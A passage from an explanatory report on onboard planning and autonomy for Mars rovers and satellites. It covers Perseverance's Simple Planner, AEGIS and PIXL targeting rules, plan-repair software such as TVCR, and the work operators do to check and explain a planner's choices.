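The ground software enforced this by adding constraints to every plan. These constraints fixed the order of activities, reduced how many ran in parallel and limited how far each could shift. Connell and colleagues say the extra development work was worthwhile because it built trust and let engineers test the software in phases.

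In this stage, the rover used the time it saved mainly to sleep. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes the aim as saving energy for future sols. In the short-morning example, the rover would finish 50 minutes early and go to sleep with more charge in its battery. The team could use that energy in a later plan, but the planner could not use it for extra science the same day.

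Operators came to trust the planner once they saw it save time and energy as intended. Waldram writes that the first stage achieved many of the energy savings but constrained the plans too much. Apart from urgent fixes and updates to procedures, lifting those restrictions became the team's highest priority.

In the second stage, the planner could change the order of activities within the team's constraints, start drives earlier and add optional activities. Suppose the rover is free at 11:10 and its next activity is a picture that needs the light after 12:00, followed by a 40-minute measurement. In the first stage, the measurement had to wait for the picture, but in the second the rover could measure from 11:10 to 11:50 and still take the picture at noon. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the last ground functions the team wanted were available by May 2024.

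The original plan also had a third stage, whose main features were pausing activities for radio contacts and running the instruments on the arm, according to *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports that, in practice, a "simpler" Simple Planner improved efficiency enough to meet the mission's objectives.

### Features the mission left off

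The flight software can do considerably more than the mission uses. Waldram lists six examples of functions that "were not, and will not be" switched on:

- switch groups
- expanding activities
- preferred times
- optimization of data volume
- complex dependencies, which combine several conditions with "and" and "or"
- pausing an activity during a radio contact with an orbiter

He says the reasons varied, but in every case the function was not useful enough in operations to justify the work it required, including testing the software, developing procedures and rehearsing with the teams concerned.

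As late as April 2022, Gaines and colleagues listed switch groups, expanding activities and optional activities as features for later phases. Of these, only optional activities came into use in the form described. Agrawal and colleagues had shown in simulation that switch groups could work without displacing mandatory activities, so the mission's decision does not mean the method had failed.

Hazelrig and colleagues rank 16 planner functions by usefulness, which they define as a combination of time and energy saved, on the rover or on the ground, and science return over time. Autonomous waking and sleeping ranks first and autonomous heating second. The division between the functions the mission gave the planner and those it did not falls roughly in the middle of the ranking.

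| Rank | Function | Used in operations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | changing the order of activities | yes |
| 7 | optional activities | yes |
| 8 | preferred times | no |
| 10 | limit on new data | no |
| 11 | switch groups | no |
| 12 | expanding activities in general | no |
| 13 | pausing and resuming | no |

The ranking reflects the team's judgement rather than measured gains, and it comes from a talk in March 2025, when the team already knew which functions it was using. Still, it suggests that the mission got most of what it wanted from better timing, and that choosing among versions of an activity would have added relatively little.

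Neither Waldram nor Hazelrig and colleagues give a separate reason for dropping switch groups. One possible reason is that optional activities can serve much of the same purpose. A team that wants a 4×4 mosaic but will settle for a 1×4 can make the first four pictures mandatory and the other twelve optional. If the optional pictures have the lowest priority, they cannot take time from mandatory work, so the team needs no guards. But the rover may take those twelve pictures hours later, in different light, and may have to warm the camera again. When a scientist needs the whole mosaic at once, a switch group would still be better.

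Leaving preferred times off has a more visible effect. Hazelrig and colleagues advise training users to accept that, nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as its window allows, even if waiting would save energy. A scientist who wants a picture near noon therefore has to narrow the window around noon, which makes the activity harder to schedule.

Moffi and colleagues say the data check was dropped because it gained too little efficiency. In flight, the planner therefore decides based on time and energy. The team presumably has to make sure beforehand that the data from all the optional activities will fit.

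Without the pause function, an activity that cannot run during a radio contact needs one unbroken block of time. If the rover has 40 minutes before a contact and 40 minutes after it, an hour-long activity does not fit, although 80 minutes are available in total.

### Longer drives without expanding activities

Moffi and colleagues appear to contradict Waldram about expanding activities. Their December 2024 overview lists "expanding drives up to SOC [state of charge] limit" among the second-stage capabilities, both in the original plan and in the account of what happened. Three months later, Waldram puts expanding activities among the functions the mission will never use, but he also says the second stage allows longer drives.

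The mission probably achieved longer drives without a true expanding activity, in which the planner would set the activity's length according to the time and energy available. Waldram describes a simpler arrangement for drives, in which the planner chooses only when to start. It starts the drive early if previous work has finished and the motors are warm. The rover then drives until a cutoff time set by the team, though the prepared command sequence can end the drive sooner if the battery runs too low.

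This works for driving because a drive can stop almost anywhere and every extra metre is useful, whereas a chemical measurement that stops halfway may be worthless. Hazelrig and colleagues call the unused function "general", which is consistent with the mission having a special solution for drives and not using expansion for other activities.

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the rover's average speed in standard autonomous driving up to December 2025 as about 93 metres an hour. At that rate, the 25 minutes saved in the plan-file example would be enough to drive about 39 metres farther.

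### What flexible timing has gained

The published totals show how much the mission has used the planner.

| | By 29 January 2025 | By 25 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 |
| Scheduling cycles | 6,917 | 10,688 |
| Activities requested by the team | 7,810 | 11,864 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 |

The January figures come from Waldram and the September figures from Chien. The average was about 18 activities per sol on both dates. The totals show that the planner could run a complex mission for nearly two years, but not how much less the rover would have done with fixed sequences.

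The clearest measured gain is in driving. Gaines reports that the planner added nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year, typically tens of metres per drive and up to 75 metres on one. At 93 metres an hour, 800 metres is less than nine hours of driving. It is about 6 percent of the 13 kilometres the rover had covered by January 2025, and a somewhat larger share of the distance covered in that first year. The gain came from starting drives earlier and sometimes stopping later, so it shows the value of flexible timing, not of choosing among activities.

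Other long drives are harder to attribute. On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, a record for a single sol. Maimone and colleagues credit the operations team, which made sure the drive could begin as soon as the motors were warm. The team also accounted for the tilt of the ground so that the rover could drive later without the Sun shining into its cameras.

The planner was also useful when activities failed. On sols 942 and 947, soon after it came into use, the rover failed to collect a rock sample. Under a master sequence, the rover would have stayed awake and kept its equipment warm for steps it could no longer perform. The planner dropped those steps and shut the rover down. Moffi and colleagues estimate that this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge, and say it let the team try again without spending a sol recharging. The third attempt succeeded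 in a plan that began on sol 949, which also had room for a drive of more than 300 metres.

The team had already specified which steps depended on the success of others, so when a step failed, the planner only had to recognise that the steps depending on it could no longer run. It needed neither alternative versions nor optional activities to do this.

Flexible timing helps with delays too. If a motor takes longer than predicted to warm up, a fixed sequence may fail because it uses the motor too soon. The planner can wait as long as the activity's window allows. On sol 1250, part of the arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than predicted, and the rover still completed its arm work and a later drive. Hazelrig and colleagues say this flexibility prevented several unnecessary faults during the Martian winter.

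Perseverance's operators estimate that in the first year, the planner saved about 10 percent of the output of the rover's nuclear generator, but that about half of this energy went to waste. The ground's power model predicts a lower charge than the rover has, so the team plans less work than the battery could support. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans up to September 2024, 35 ended with the battery more than 90 percent full, which left little room to store further savings. Waldram explains that the planner then uses up the excess by keeping the computer awake.

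Part of the benefit therefore depends on better predictions on the ground. Hazelrig and colleagues acknowledged in March 2025 that the mission was using three power models and had not reconciled them.

### The forecast of 70 sols

During development, mission planners forecast that Simple Planner would shorten the rover's prime mission by about 70 sols, according to Moffi and colleagues. The prime mission was to last one and a half Martian years, or about 1,000 sols, so the forecast reduction was roughly 7 percent.

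The flight record cannot confirm the forecast, because the team has not published how many sols the planner saved. At the forecast rate, it would have saved about 46 sols over 656 sols of use. The forecast also dates from when the plan still included a third stage. The mission had hoped to begin using the planner 90 days after landing, but began more than two and a half years after landing, when the prime mission was nearly over.

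Chien thinks moving faster from one site or sample to the next is more valuable than fitting extra activities into a sol. When the rover finishes with more charge, the team can skip a recharging sol and move on to the next step of its main work. In the case of the failed sampling attempts, the operators estimate that the team would have needed three more planning cycles to reach the same point with the old system. A few cases like this could matter more than many extra pictures, but they are harder to count because the team would have planned every later sol differently.

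### What optional activities add

Optional activities give the planner its only real choice about what to include. They also let the team work around its own cautious energy forecasts. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that the ground power model does not count optional activities, so the team can add them to a plan that already appears to use all the available energy. These activities tend to run even when the model predicts there will not be enough energy.

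Atmospheric observations are the usual example of optional activities. Waldram says they typically run at the same time each day if they fit, and that "overwhelmingly, they do fit". Citing an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, starting with sol 1319, Chien says the rover completed 96 percent of its optional activities, which added about 7.7 percent to the number of direct activities.

These figures imply that the planner rarely faced hard choices. If the rover carried out about 18 activities per sol, including the optional ones, about 1.3 of them were optional. At that rate, an optional activity failed to run only about once every 19 sols, and faults may have caused some of those failures rather than a lack of time or energy. The planner was mostly using time and energy that the ground team had not predicted would be available.

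How much adaptivity this represents depends on the comparison. The gain is the full 7.7 percent against a fixed plan based on the same cautious estimates. But if the ground team had predicted time and energy accurately, it could have scheduled nearly all of these activities as ordinary work, and the planner's freedom to skip them would have mattered only in the remaining 4 percent of cases. That freedom is still useful because the team doesn't know beforehand which cases those will be, and a mandatory activity that didn't fit might have displaced something more important.

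The high success rate may also mean that the team offered too few options. If it had offered twice as many and only 70 percent had run, the addition would have risen from 7.7 percent to about 11 percent. Waldram lists more optional activities, more consistent power models and a lower permitted battery charge as ways to use energy that is now wasted.

A 7.7 percent increase in the number of activities does not necessarily mean 7.7 percent more science, because a short weather observation and a long drive each count as one activity. The value of an observation can also depend on when it happens. The rover once filmed for dust devils two hours earlier than planned, and a scientist welcomed the change because the earlier time was better for seeing them. The planner had no information about dust devils, so the improvement was luck. The window was wide enough that the planner could equally have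 moved the filming to a worse time.

The published totals do not separate the effect of optional activities from that of flexible timing. Separating them is hard because an optional activity often runs in time freed when earlier work finishes early. Engineers could estimate the two effects separately with the mission's ground simulator, which can run both the old and the new kind of plan. They could use the recorded durations and temperatures from a set of sols to simulate each sol with a master sequence, with flexible timing alone, and with optional activities added. The difference between the last two results would estimate the contribution of the optional activities.

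## Approving rules and templates instead of a list

People think of every item on a menu beforehand, so a menu can't include observing a rock that nobody on Earth has seen. A rover comes across such rocks whenever it drives. After a drive, it may have hours of daylight and enough charge to use its instruments, but without pictures of the new place, the team cannot say where to point the instruments. Adding more options does not help, because each finished command needs a direction.

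Ground operators can instead approve a rule for choosing a target, or a template that leaves the target blank, like OBETTE's template for fire images. Mars rovers use rules to choose rocks and to decide how long to measure them.

### Choosing rocks by their appearance

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) is software that selects rocks for a rover's instruments. NASA JPL, the laboratory that developed it, first used it on the rover Opportunity in 2010. Since May 2016 it has aimed ChemCam, a laser instrument on Curiosity that identifies the chemical elements in a rock from a distance. Perseverance has used it since May 2022 with a similar instrument, SuperCam. A full run has six steps:

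1. The rover takes a picture with its navigation cameras.
2. The software looks for edges in the picture and joins them into outlines of rocks.
3. It measures each rock's size, shape, brightness, orientation and distance.
4. It discards rocks that are unsafe or unsuitable to target.
5. It ranks the others against a target profile, a set of preferred features that scientists have chosen.
6. It points the instrument at the best match and takes the measurement.

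This takes between 150 and 450 seconds on the rover's processor, depending mainly on how many targets the software finds. Before it moves the instrument, AEGIS checks the direction against the Sun's position and zones set by operators. It also checks for collisions with the rover's body, given the current position of the arm and suspension. According to NASA JPL, no action AEGIS has commanded on Perseverance has triggered the rover's safety protections.

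*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports results from Curiosity's first year with the software. Over the last 2.5 kilometres of driving, AEGIS chose the material scientists most wanted more than 93 percent of the time, compared with the paper's estimate of about 24 percent without it. Over the first four years, NASA JPL puts the rate at more than 86 percent, compared with less than 20 percent for blind aiming.

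The blind rates are expected values rather than results from a trial, but the difference is too large for a modest error in them to matter. A more important limitation is that the percentages measure only how often the rover found the kind of rock that scientists had asked for. AEGIS can pick a rock that nobody foresaw, but only if scientists anticipated its type. If the profile favours pale bedrock, AEGIS may pass over a strange dark stone that a geologist would have chosen at once.

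AEGIS chooses a rock only by its appearance, so the rock's chemistry can still be a surprise. On sol 1612, AEGIS on Curiosity chose a target with the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had ever measured. This and another unusual target led the science team to plan follow-up campaigns.

The scientists use AEGIS often. In its first year on Curiosity, it directed ChemCam 54 times, on almost every drive for which there was enough power, according to NASA JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*. By 11 May 2026, it had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. During one 83-sol campaign on Perseverance, 45 of 48 plans included it, and in 35 of them it chose at least half of the laser targets. After AEGIS was introduced, ChemCam's average rose from 255 to 311 laser shots per sol. NASA JPL calls this a 25 percent increase, although the two figures give 22 percent.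 Other changes may also have contributed to the increase.

Choosing targets on board also brings results sooner. Roger Wiens, SuperCam's principal investigator, explains in Space.com's *Pew pew! Perseverance rover on Mars picks its own prize rocks* (2022) that the rover normally observes the team's targets the following day, but can measure targets it picks itself right after a drive. In one case, the early data showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the rover drove on without taking time to sample them.

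AEGIS has a second mode that leaves the rover much less choice. The team selects a small feature, such as a mineral vein, and AEGIS finds it in a close-up picture and corrects the aim before the laser fires. The mast's pointing is typically uncertain by about 2 milliradians, or 6 millimetres at a distance of 3 metres, which is enough to miss a thin vein.

### Longer measurements within a fixed allowance

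PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance's arm, maps the elements in a patch of rock point by point. *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses which points to measure for longer. A common scan covers 5 by 7 millimetres in 2,337 points, with a 10-second reading at each, and takes about ten hours. Longer readings are more precise, but another 30 seconds at every point would add more than 19 hours.

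The team cannot predict where the interesting grains will be. It therefore gives PIXL an allowance of 22.5 minutes, enough for 45 extra readings of 30 seconds, and a set of up to 32 rules for using it. After each short reading, the software reduces the X-ray spectrum to 22 numbers, each measuring the signal in a band around a peak of interest. Almost all the rules then compare these numbers with a pattern:

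$$\frac{\vec w\cdot\vec\psi}{|\vec w|\,|\vec\psi|}>\beta$$

Here $\vec\psi$ is the list of 22 numbers, $\vec w$ is the pattern in the rule, and $\beta$ is a threshold between −1 and 1. The left side equals 1 if the reading has exactly the same proportions as the pattern, however strong the signal is.

An invented example is a rule with only three bands, for phosphorus, calcium and iron. Its pattern is (1, 1, 0), for a mineral rich in the first two, and its threshold is 0.9. A reading of (3, 4, 1) scores 0.97, so PIXL stays for another 30 seconds. A reading of (1, 1, 6), which is mostly iron, scores 0.23, so PIXL moves on.

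The team derives most patterns from earlier scans. It marks each scanned point as above or below a chosen concentration of a compound, then fits the pattern that best separates the two groups. For compounds PIXL had not yet encountered, the team worked out patterns from diagrams of how three components mix. A rule can therefore cover a mineral the mission has never seen, as long as someone thought to look for it.

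Lawson and colleagues report that the rules reliably triggered long readings for carbonates, phosphates and spinels, a group of oxide minerals. By publication, PIXL had used the feature for more than 951 sols and on more than 52 scans. A long reading raises the total time at a point from 10 to 40 seconds. This doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, which grows with the square root of time.

The allowance limits how much time a bad rule can waste, but it can also run out too soon. PIXL decides whether to take a long reading at each point before it scans the next. If one point in ten contained carbonate, spread evenly, and each triggered a long reading, PIXL would use all 45 long readings in the first fifth of the scan and have none left for a rarer mineral near the end. A team that expects this can make the carbonate rule stricter or leave it out.

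### Inserting fragments and checking the plan again

AEGIS and PIXL work within time that the team has set aside. If an unplanned observation needs more time or energy than the team set aside, it affects the rest of the plan, and the onboard software has to work out which planned activities to change or drop. *On-board Timeline Validation and Repair* (Fox, Long and colleagues, 2006) describes a feasibility study, funded by the European Space Agency (ESA), that tested a way of doing this. The study's software, TVCR, ran on a ground simulator with the flight software of Beagle 2, a lander lost at Mars in 2003.

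People on the ground divide the plan into fragments, which are groups of actions with one purpose, such as preparing, using and stowing an instrument. Each fragment has a priority, and they can add constraints that could not be worked out from a model of the hardware. For example, the lander could grind a rock before photographing it, but scientists want the picture first. They also send spare fragments, called opportunities, which resemble Perseverance's optional activities.

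If TVCR predicts that part of the plan will fail, it first waits as long as it safely can, because earlier activities may use less than expected and remove the problem. It then repairs the plan in four steps:

1. It removes the fragments affected by the failure, along with any that depend on them.
2. It simulates the remaining plan, including battery charge, and removes the least important fragments until the plan is feasible.
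3. It adds opportunities in order of priority wherever they fit, with small linking actions such as repositioning the arm.
4. It checks the altered plan again.

An opportunity can also be a diagnostic test that may run only if an instrument has failed. Fox and colleagues write that in the usual cycle, the first chance to run such a test comes two days after the failure, and normal work resumes on the fourth day. With TVCR, the test could run on the day of the failure, and normal work could resume on the third day. They call this comparison simplified and somewhat optimistic.

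They tested one plan against three failures: a spectrometer that had broken before the plan arrived, a spectrometer that broke during its first use, and a battery that started with too little charge. TVCR produced a workable plan each time and inserted an environmental measurement where one was suitable. Without TVCR, the lander abandoned almost the whole plan in the first case. At the estimated speed of the lander's processor, checking a plan of about two sols took less than 3 seconds and repairing it took less than 6. These three constructed cases show that the mechanism works, but not how much science it would save over a mission.

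### Templates for targets found on the way

These opportunities were still a list, with every detail specified. The British project Autonomous Robotic Scientist changed that by leaving blanks in the fragments for a place and a target. Long, Wood and colleagues, in *On-board Plan Modification for Opportunistic Science* (2009), explain how a rover fills them in when it notices a rock in the middle of a drive. TVCR names the rover's current position and splits the drive in two there. It then checks whether there is enough time and energy to stop for a close-up picture. If the picture looks promising, TVCR checks whether there is enough time and energy to drive up to the rock and place an instrument on it.

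A score sets the priority of fragments for a new rock. Woods, Shaw and colleagues (2009), in *Autonomous Science for an ExoMars Rover–Like Mission*, designed the score to copy the way geologists work in the field. The score is the sum of points for features such as layers, grain size and colour, multiplied by a factor for data quality and a weight for the local geology.

| Target | Points | Quality | Local weight | Score |
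|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-bedded sandstone | 1,245 | 1 | 1 | 1,245 |
| Salt deposit | 210 | 1 | 10 | 2,100 |
| Carbonate | 10,004 | 0.25 | 1 | 2,501 |
| Basalt with gas bubbles | 65 | 1 | 1 | 65 |

The scientists gave carbonate 9,999 points, so it ranks first even when the data are poor. This scoring was planned for a much richer system than the trial version they built, which scored only whether a rock was layered and whether it was dark or light.

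A new rock can displace less important work in the plan, whereas the opportunities in the Beagle 2 study used only spare resources. Long and colleagues recommend that a rover use its resources on a good rock now rather than save them for a possible better one later, because weighing the two properly would require probabilities for what lies ahead, which a mission is unlikely to have. If TVCR cannot fit the new work in after a fixed number of attempts, it cuts the original plan down to the part that is still feasible.

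The project lasted 12 months and ended with a live trial witnessed by ESA, according to PRoViScout's *CREST Robotic Scientist*. The team used a half-size model of the chassis planned for ExoMars, a European Mars rover, with a simple dummy arm. At both decision points, they made TVCR accept the new work in some runs and reject it in others by moving a planned radio contact, which had the highest priority. The model could not navigate by itself, so people drove it to the rock. The trial was therefore a weak test of everything except the resource check, which it tested well.

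### Planners that build their own schedules

Even a template contains steps that people have put in order. Some engineers would rather send the spacecraft goals and let it work out the steps, as CASPER did on Earth Observing-1. Remote Agent also flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for 48 hours. Pralet and colleagues add IPEX, a small satellite launched in 2013, on which CASPER adjusted plans to actual durations and resource use for at least a year.

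MEXEC (Multi-mission EXECutive), a planner developed by Troesch and colleagues, is a more recent example. It flew on ASTERIA, a small space telescope, from 4 to 20 September 2019 and ran observations of a star, New York City, the Moon and the asteroid Vesta. For this flight, the team set it up to copy ordinary command sequences, with every task in a fixed order. All the tasks ran, with occasional delays of a second. The flight showed that MEXEC could operate a satellite, but it hardly used MEXEC's ability to replan.

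The team meant to test replanning on a second flight, but lost contact with the satellite, ASTERIA, and used a ground testbed instead. ASTERIA turned itself with spinning wheels, and outside forces slowly built up momentum in them. Too much momentum would put the satellite into safe mode and make it miss the next observations, so operators scheduled cautiously. MEXEC monitored the momentum and, at a limit below the one for safe mode, started a prepared sequence to shed it. MEXEC also took observations off the schedule and put them back once the level was safe.

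Momentum passed the limit four times on the testbed, and MEXEC recovered each time without safe mode. All four cases happened between tasks and every task could still run, so MEXEC never had to choose which observation to drop. The recoveries also relied on commands and templates that people had written. A list with one conditional block, "shed momentum if it exceeds this limit", could probably have handled much of the recovery.

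Maderna and Morgese (2026), in *Onboard Planning and Scheduling for Autonomous Satellite Operations Towards Multi-Agent Cooperation*, argue more broadly for planning from goals. Both work at AIKO, an Italian company developing such a planner. They cite VAMOS as an example of systems that repair schedules made on the ground, and write that purely reactive approaches "can be short-sighted and suboptimal". Their planner combines a long-term plan with quick adjustments during execution.

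The long-term part starts with an incomplete plan and a list of goals. Some goals are permanent, such as keeping the battery charged, and others are requests to photograph a certain place at a certain time. The planner looks for flaws, such as two overlapping activities or a battery that would run too low in the worst case. It tries a remedy for each flaw, and if that doesn't work, it goes back and tries another. The finished plan leaves some timing open, which the second part uses while the satellite is operating.

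In their main example, the satellite saves energy by taking pictures less often over cloud. It then extends the observation until the battery or memory reaches a limit. This is useful, but an expanding activity on a menu could do the same.

The criticism that VAMOS is short-sighted is only partly right, because its thresholds already reserve resources for more important images later. It does not reserve any for unexpected fires. A planner working from goals could not foresee those fires either, but it could rearrange more of the schedule afterwards. The labels are also used inconsistently. Maderna and Giordana (2023), in *Proactive-reactive on-board planning for complete goal-oriented automation*, discuss MEXEC among the reactive systems, whereas the 2026 paper cites it for the opposite weakness, a long-term plan that usually has to be remade when something unexpected happens.

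The evidence for AIKO's planner comes mainly from simulation. Maderna and Giordana state that it outperformed conventional ground control in simulated Earth observation, but they give no figures. According to the 2026 paper, parts of the system were tested in orbit between 2023 and 2026, and a demonstration of the complete system is expected in 2027. The paper's numerical tests cover a separate scheme for sharing requests among up to 150 simulated satellites.

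### Checking a rule without listing its outcomes

The advantage of a list over all these designs is that people can examine the content of every option before the spacecraft uses it. With PIXL, there are about 10<sup>95</sup> ways to choose 45 points out of 2,337, so nobody can check the outcomes of its rules one by one.

This hardly matters for PIXL, because each of those outcomes uses at most 22.5 extra minutes and none moves the instrument outside the scan. The team can also test new rules on old data. Lawson and colleagues found that their ground simulation exactly reproduced the choices PIXL had made on Mars, so they can count good and bad triggers before sending new rules. These tests cannot include a rock unlike any that PIXL has measured.

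Rules that weigh one target against another are harder to judge. In the scoring example, carbonate scores 2,501 and salt scores 2,100. If the scientists raised the local weight for salt from 10 to 12, salt would score 2,520 and the rover would choose salt instead. Either weight looks reasonable by itself, and the team would see the effect of the change only when the rover found both minerals. With a list, the team would have ranked the two directly.

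For an Earth observation satellite, Pralet and colleagues chose simple decision rules over "black-box" planners, partly so that they could guarantee certain properties, such as that an important request always comes before a less important one. Such a guarantee covers situations that nobody has listed, but it works only for properties that people can state exactly. It is easy to state that a spacecraft must never point at the Sun, for example, but hard to state how to choose the rock a geologist would choose.

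With templates and goals, the spacecraft does more of the checking, and its checks are only as good as its model. TVCR's model of Beagle 2 used hourly temperatures and an approximate power curve, so Fox and colleagues needed cautious estimates for each activity to cover the errors. They also doubted that scientists and operators would give up tight control without much more experience of such software. Given this reluctance, Long and colleagues called TVCR "an acceptable compromise" because it replans only within limits that people on the ground define.

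A team can also put a rule on the list of approved activities. When Perseverance's plan includes AEGIS, the team has approved the measurement, the instrument and the target profile, and AEGIS chooses only which rock the laser will hit. If it chooses badly, the mission loses a few minutes and measures an uninteresting rock.

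## What alternatives cost operators to prepare and check

A team that adds an option to a plan has to write the option's commands and estimate the time and energy it needs. The team must also check how the option combines with the rest of the plan. Afterwards, it must work out why the planner did or did not choose the option.

### Writing an option and estimating its needs

In the plan file that Connell and colleagues describe, each Perseverance activity has more than 20 entries, including the rate at which it produces data and a second command sequence that cleans up if the planner ends the activity early. Formulas in the ground software predict the duration, energy use and data volume. A mosaic in three sizes would need three sets of predictions, though many other entries could stay the same.

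The commands must also obey flight rules, which restrict how operators may use the rover. Hazelrig and colleagues put the number of rules at about 800 and recall that software could check only about 60 of them when the mission was preparing to land. Teams checked the rest mostly by hand. A larger mosaic mainly repeats the commands of a smaller one, so operators could reuse much of that checking. An alternative that used a different instrument would need a new check.

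For an optional activity, the team must also decide what happens to later work if the planner skips it. Suppose activity D follows C, and B runs so long that C misses its window. The rover loses D as well if D requires C to have finished, but D can still run if it requires only that C has either finished or dropped out of the schedule. Parjan and Gaines list seven test cases for such dependencies alone.

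Energy use is hard to estimate one option at a time because activities can share heating. Suppose two camera activities use 10 units of energy each, and warming the camera takes another 6. Together they need 26 units, and the second adds only 10 because the camera is already warm. But if the planner skips the first, the second needs 16, and a team that budgeted 10 for it would be 6 units short.

Heating also takes longer in the cold morning than later in the day, which may cause an activity to miss its window. To prevent this, the ground software can insert an artificial activity that makes the rover wake and start heating earlier. Hazelrig and colleagues say the team automated such precautions because doing them by hand was tedious and training everyone to apply them consistently would have been "a nightmare".

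### How quickly combinations multiply

A plan with four switch groups of three versions each allows 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 selections. If it also contains five optional activities, each of which either runs or does not, the number of selections is multiplied by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, for a total of 2,592.

| Menu | Options to write | Possible selections |
|---|---|---|
| Four switch groups | 12 | 81 |
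| Five optional activities | 5 | 32 |
| Both | 17 | 2,592 |
| Both, with a sixth optional activity | 18 | 5,184 |
| Both, with a fifth switch group | 20 | 7,776 |

A sixth optional activity adds one item to write but doubles the number of possible selections. The planner would never make some of these selections, because time, energy or the order of priority would rule them out. But the count doesn't include differences in timing. If ten other activities could each end either early or on time, there would be more than 2.6 million cases, and real durations can take far more than two values.

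The team could check options in pairs instead. The 17 options form 124 pairs that can occur in the same plan, and checking those would reveal conflicts such as two activities that need the arm at the same time. It would not reveal shortages that arise only when three or more activities are combined. For example, if the plan has 12 units of energy to spare and three optional activities need 5 each, it can fit any two of them but not all three.

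Simulating every selection would take too long for daily planning. Reich and Chien report that the workstation simulator for testing Perseverance's software runs at eight times real speed, so one sol takes about three hours. Simulating 2,592 sols at that speed would take 333 days on one machine. The simulator can skip ahead in time, and engineers can run several copies at once, but people would still have to examine the results.

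### What reserves and samples can miss

Operators can sometimes do one calculation instead of checking thousands of cases. If the largest version in each switch group and all five optional activities fit together, every smaller selection should fit too. If they do not, the team can use a guard to reserve time and energy for the mandatory activities. With the BIROS thresholds, operators do not need to list earlier choices at all.

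This reasoning holds only if doing less never causes a problem, but sometimes it does. Suppose an optional activity runs from 9:00 to 10:00, followed by arm work that needs 30 minutes of preheating at 10:00. If the planner skips the optional activity, it may start the arm work at 9:00, when preheating takes 50 minutes. Reserves also cover only the resources that someone has thought to protect.

Engineers can look for such problems by simulating a random sample of cases. If a problem affects one case in a hundred, 300 simulations have about a 95 percent chance of finding it. If it occurs in only one of the 2,592 selections, and all are equally likely, the chance falls to 11 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take almost 7,800 simulations. Even that many would not reveal a problem caused by an error in the simulator's model.

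According to Hazelrig and colleagues, Perseverance's team originally intended to "simulate the multiverse" and prevent bad outcomes before sending a plan, but it now simulates the most likely case and reacts to problems that occur. Limits on the rover's activities reduce the number of ways a day can unfold. For example, three instruments share the mast, and the rover cannot use the mast while it places an instrument with its arm. Three mast activities could run in six different orders, but two ordering rules can leave only one. The team judges that such limits generally determine how the day will go, and it relies on flight software checks and fault protection for the rest.

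The most likely case can still differ from what happens on Mars. Connell and colleagues explain that the ground simulation uses predicted temperatures and battery charge. Its activity durations also differ from those in flight, so the simulated planner may reschedule at different times.

While testing the flight software, the team also dropped a formal programme of random simulations because it had about 500 sols of real plans and measurements to use instead. Reich and Chien acknowledge that the random tests would have been critical if the planner had been in control from landing. A new mission would have no such plans and measurements to draw on. The plans also came from the period of fixed sequences, so they were better evidence of how long activities take than of how teams would use optional ones.

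### Explaining why an activity did not run

When a scheduler puts an activity in the wrong place, operators can usually see which constraint they forgot. A missing activity is harder to explain, because the cause may be any of the activities placed before it. Perseverance's team uses a ground tool called Crosscheck to find the cause (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, 2020).

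Crosscheck first looks for the point at which the activity stopped fitting. Suppose a plan has 16 activities, and the scheduler cannot place the last one, a measurement. Crosscheck runs the scheduler again with only the first eight activities and the measurement, which now fits. In further runs, the measurement does not fit with the first 12 activities, fits with the first ten, and does not fit with the first 11, so placing the eleventh activity removed the last suitable slot. The search takes four runs, whereas adding one activity at a time would take 11.

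The shortcut works only if later activities never make room for the measurement again. Some requirements, such as a need for another activity to happen first, could make it give a wrong result. Crosscheck leaves these requirements out of a trial until the trial includes the activities that could satisfy them.

It then works out which requirements conflict. Suppose the measurement takes 30 minutes and has three requirements:

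| Requirement | Times that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Run within the permitted hours | 10:00–13:00 |
| Run after the drive | from 12:00 |
| Avoid a radio contact | before 12:00 or after 14:00 |

Any two of these requirements leave at least one suitable period, but all three together leave none. Crosscheck tests each requirement alone, then in pairs, then in threes, until it finds the smallest set that cannot be satisfied. The method can be slow because each new requirement doubles the number of sets. With one requirement of each of the seven kinds that Agrawal and colleagues list, it tests at most 127 sets.

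If the requirements do leave a suitable time, Crosscheck checks whether the activity failed because of energy, heating or the rover's sleep. It also suggests which constraints to relax. In the example, the team could extend the permitted hours to 14:30 or finish the drive by 11:30.

The same method could probably explain why the largest version in a switch group did not fit. But each explanation covers one run of the scheduler, so operators would have to decide which of the many possible selections to examine.

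When the rover followed a master sequence, the plan was a good enough record of what it had done and when. Now that the rover makes its own schedules, operators need other tools to find out what happened on Mars. Connell and colleagues describe software that rebuilds the plan from telemetry, with the actual times. The team also uses the rebuilt plan to set up the next simulation. The rover sends a summary of its schedules but not every scheduling step, because that would take up too much of the radio link. For a full explanation, engineers rerun the scheduling code on the ground from the recorded starting conditions.

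Operators also have to look for faults that the planner has hidden by rescheduling. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), a study carried out at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, warns of this problem. If a heater weakens slowly, the planner may allow more time for heating. Every activity still succeeds, so engineers must examine the heater's measurements to notice the fault. The teams responsible for power, heating and data storage also need to know what the planner chose before they can judge whether their equipment behaved normally, according to the study.

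### What Perseverance's planner took to introduce

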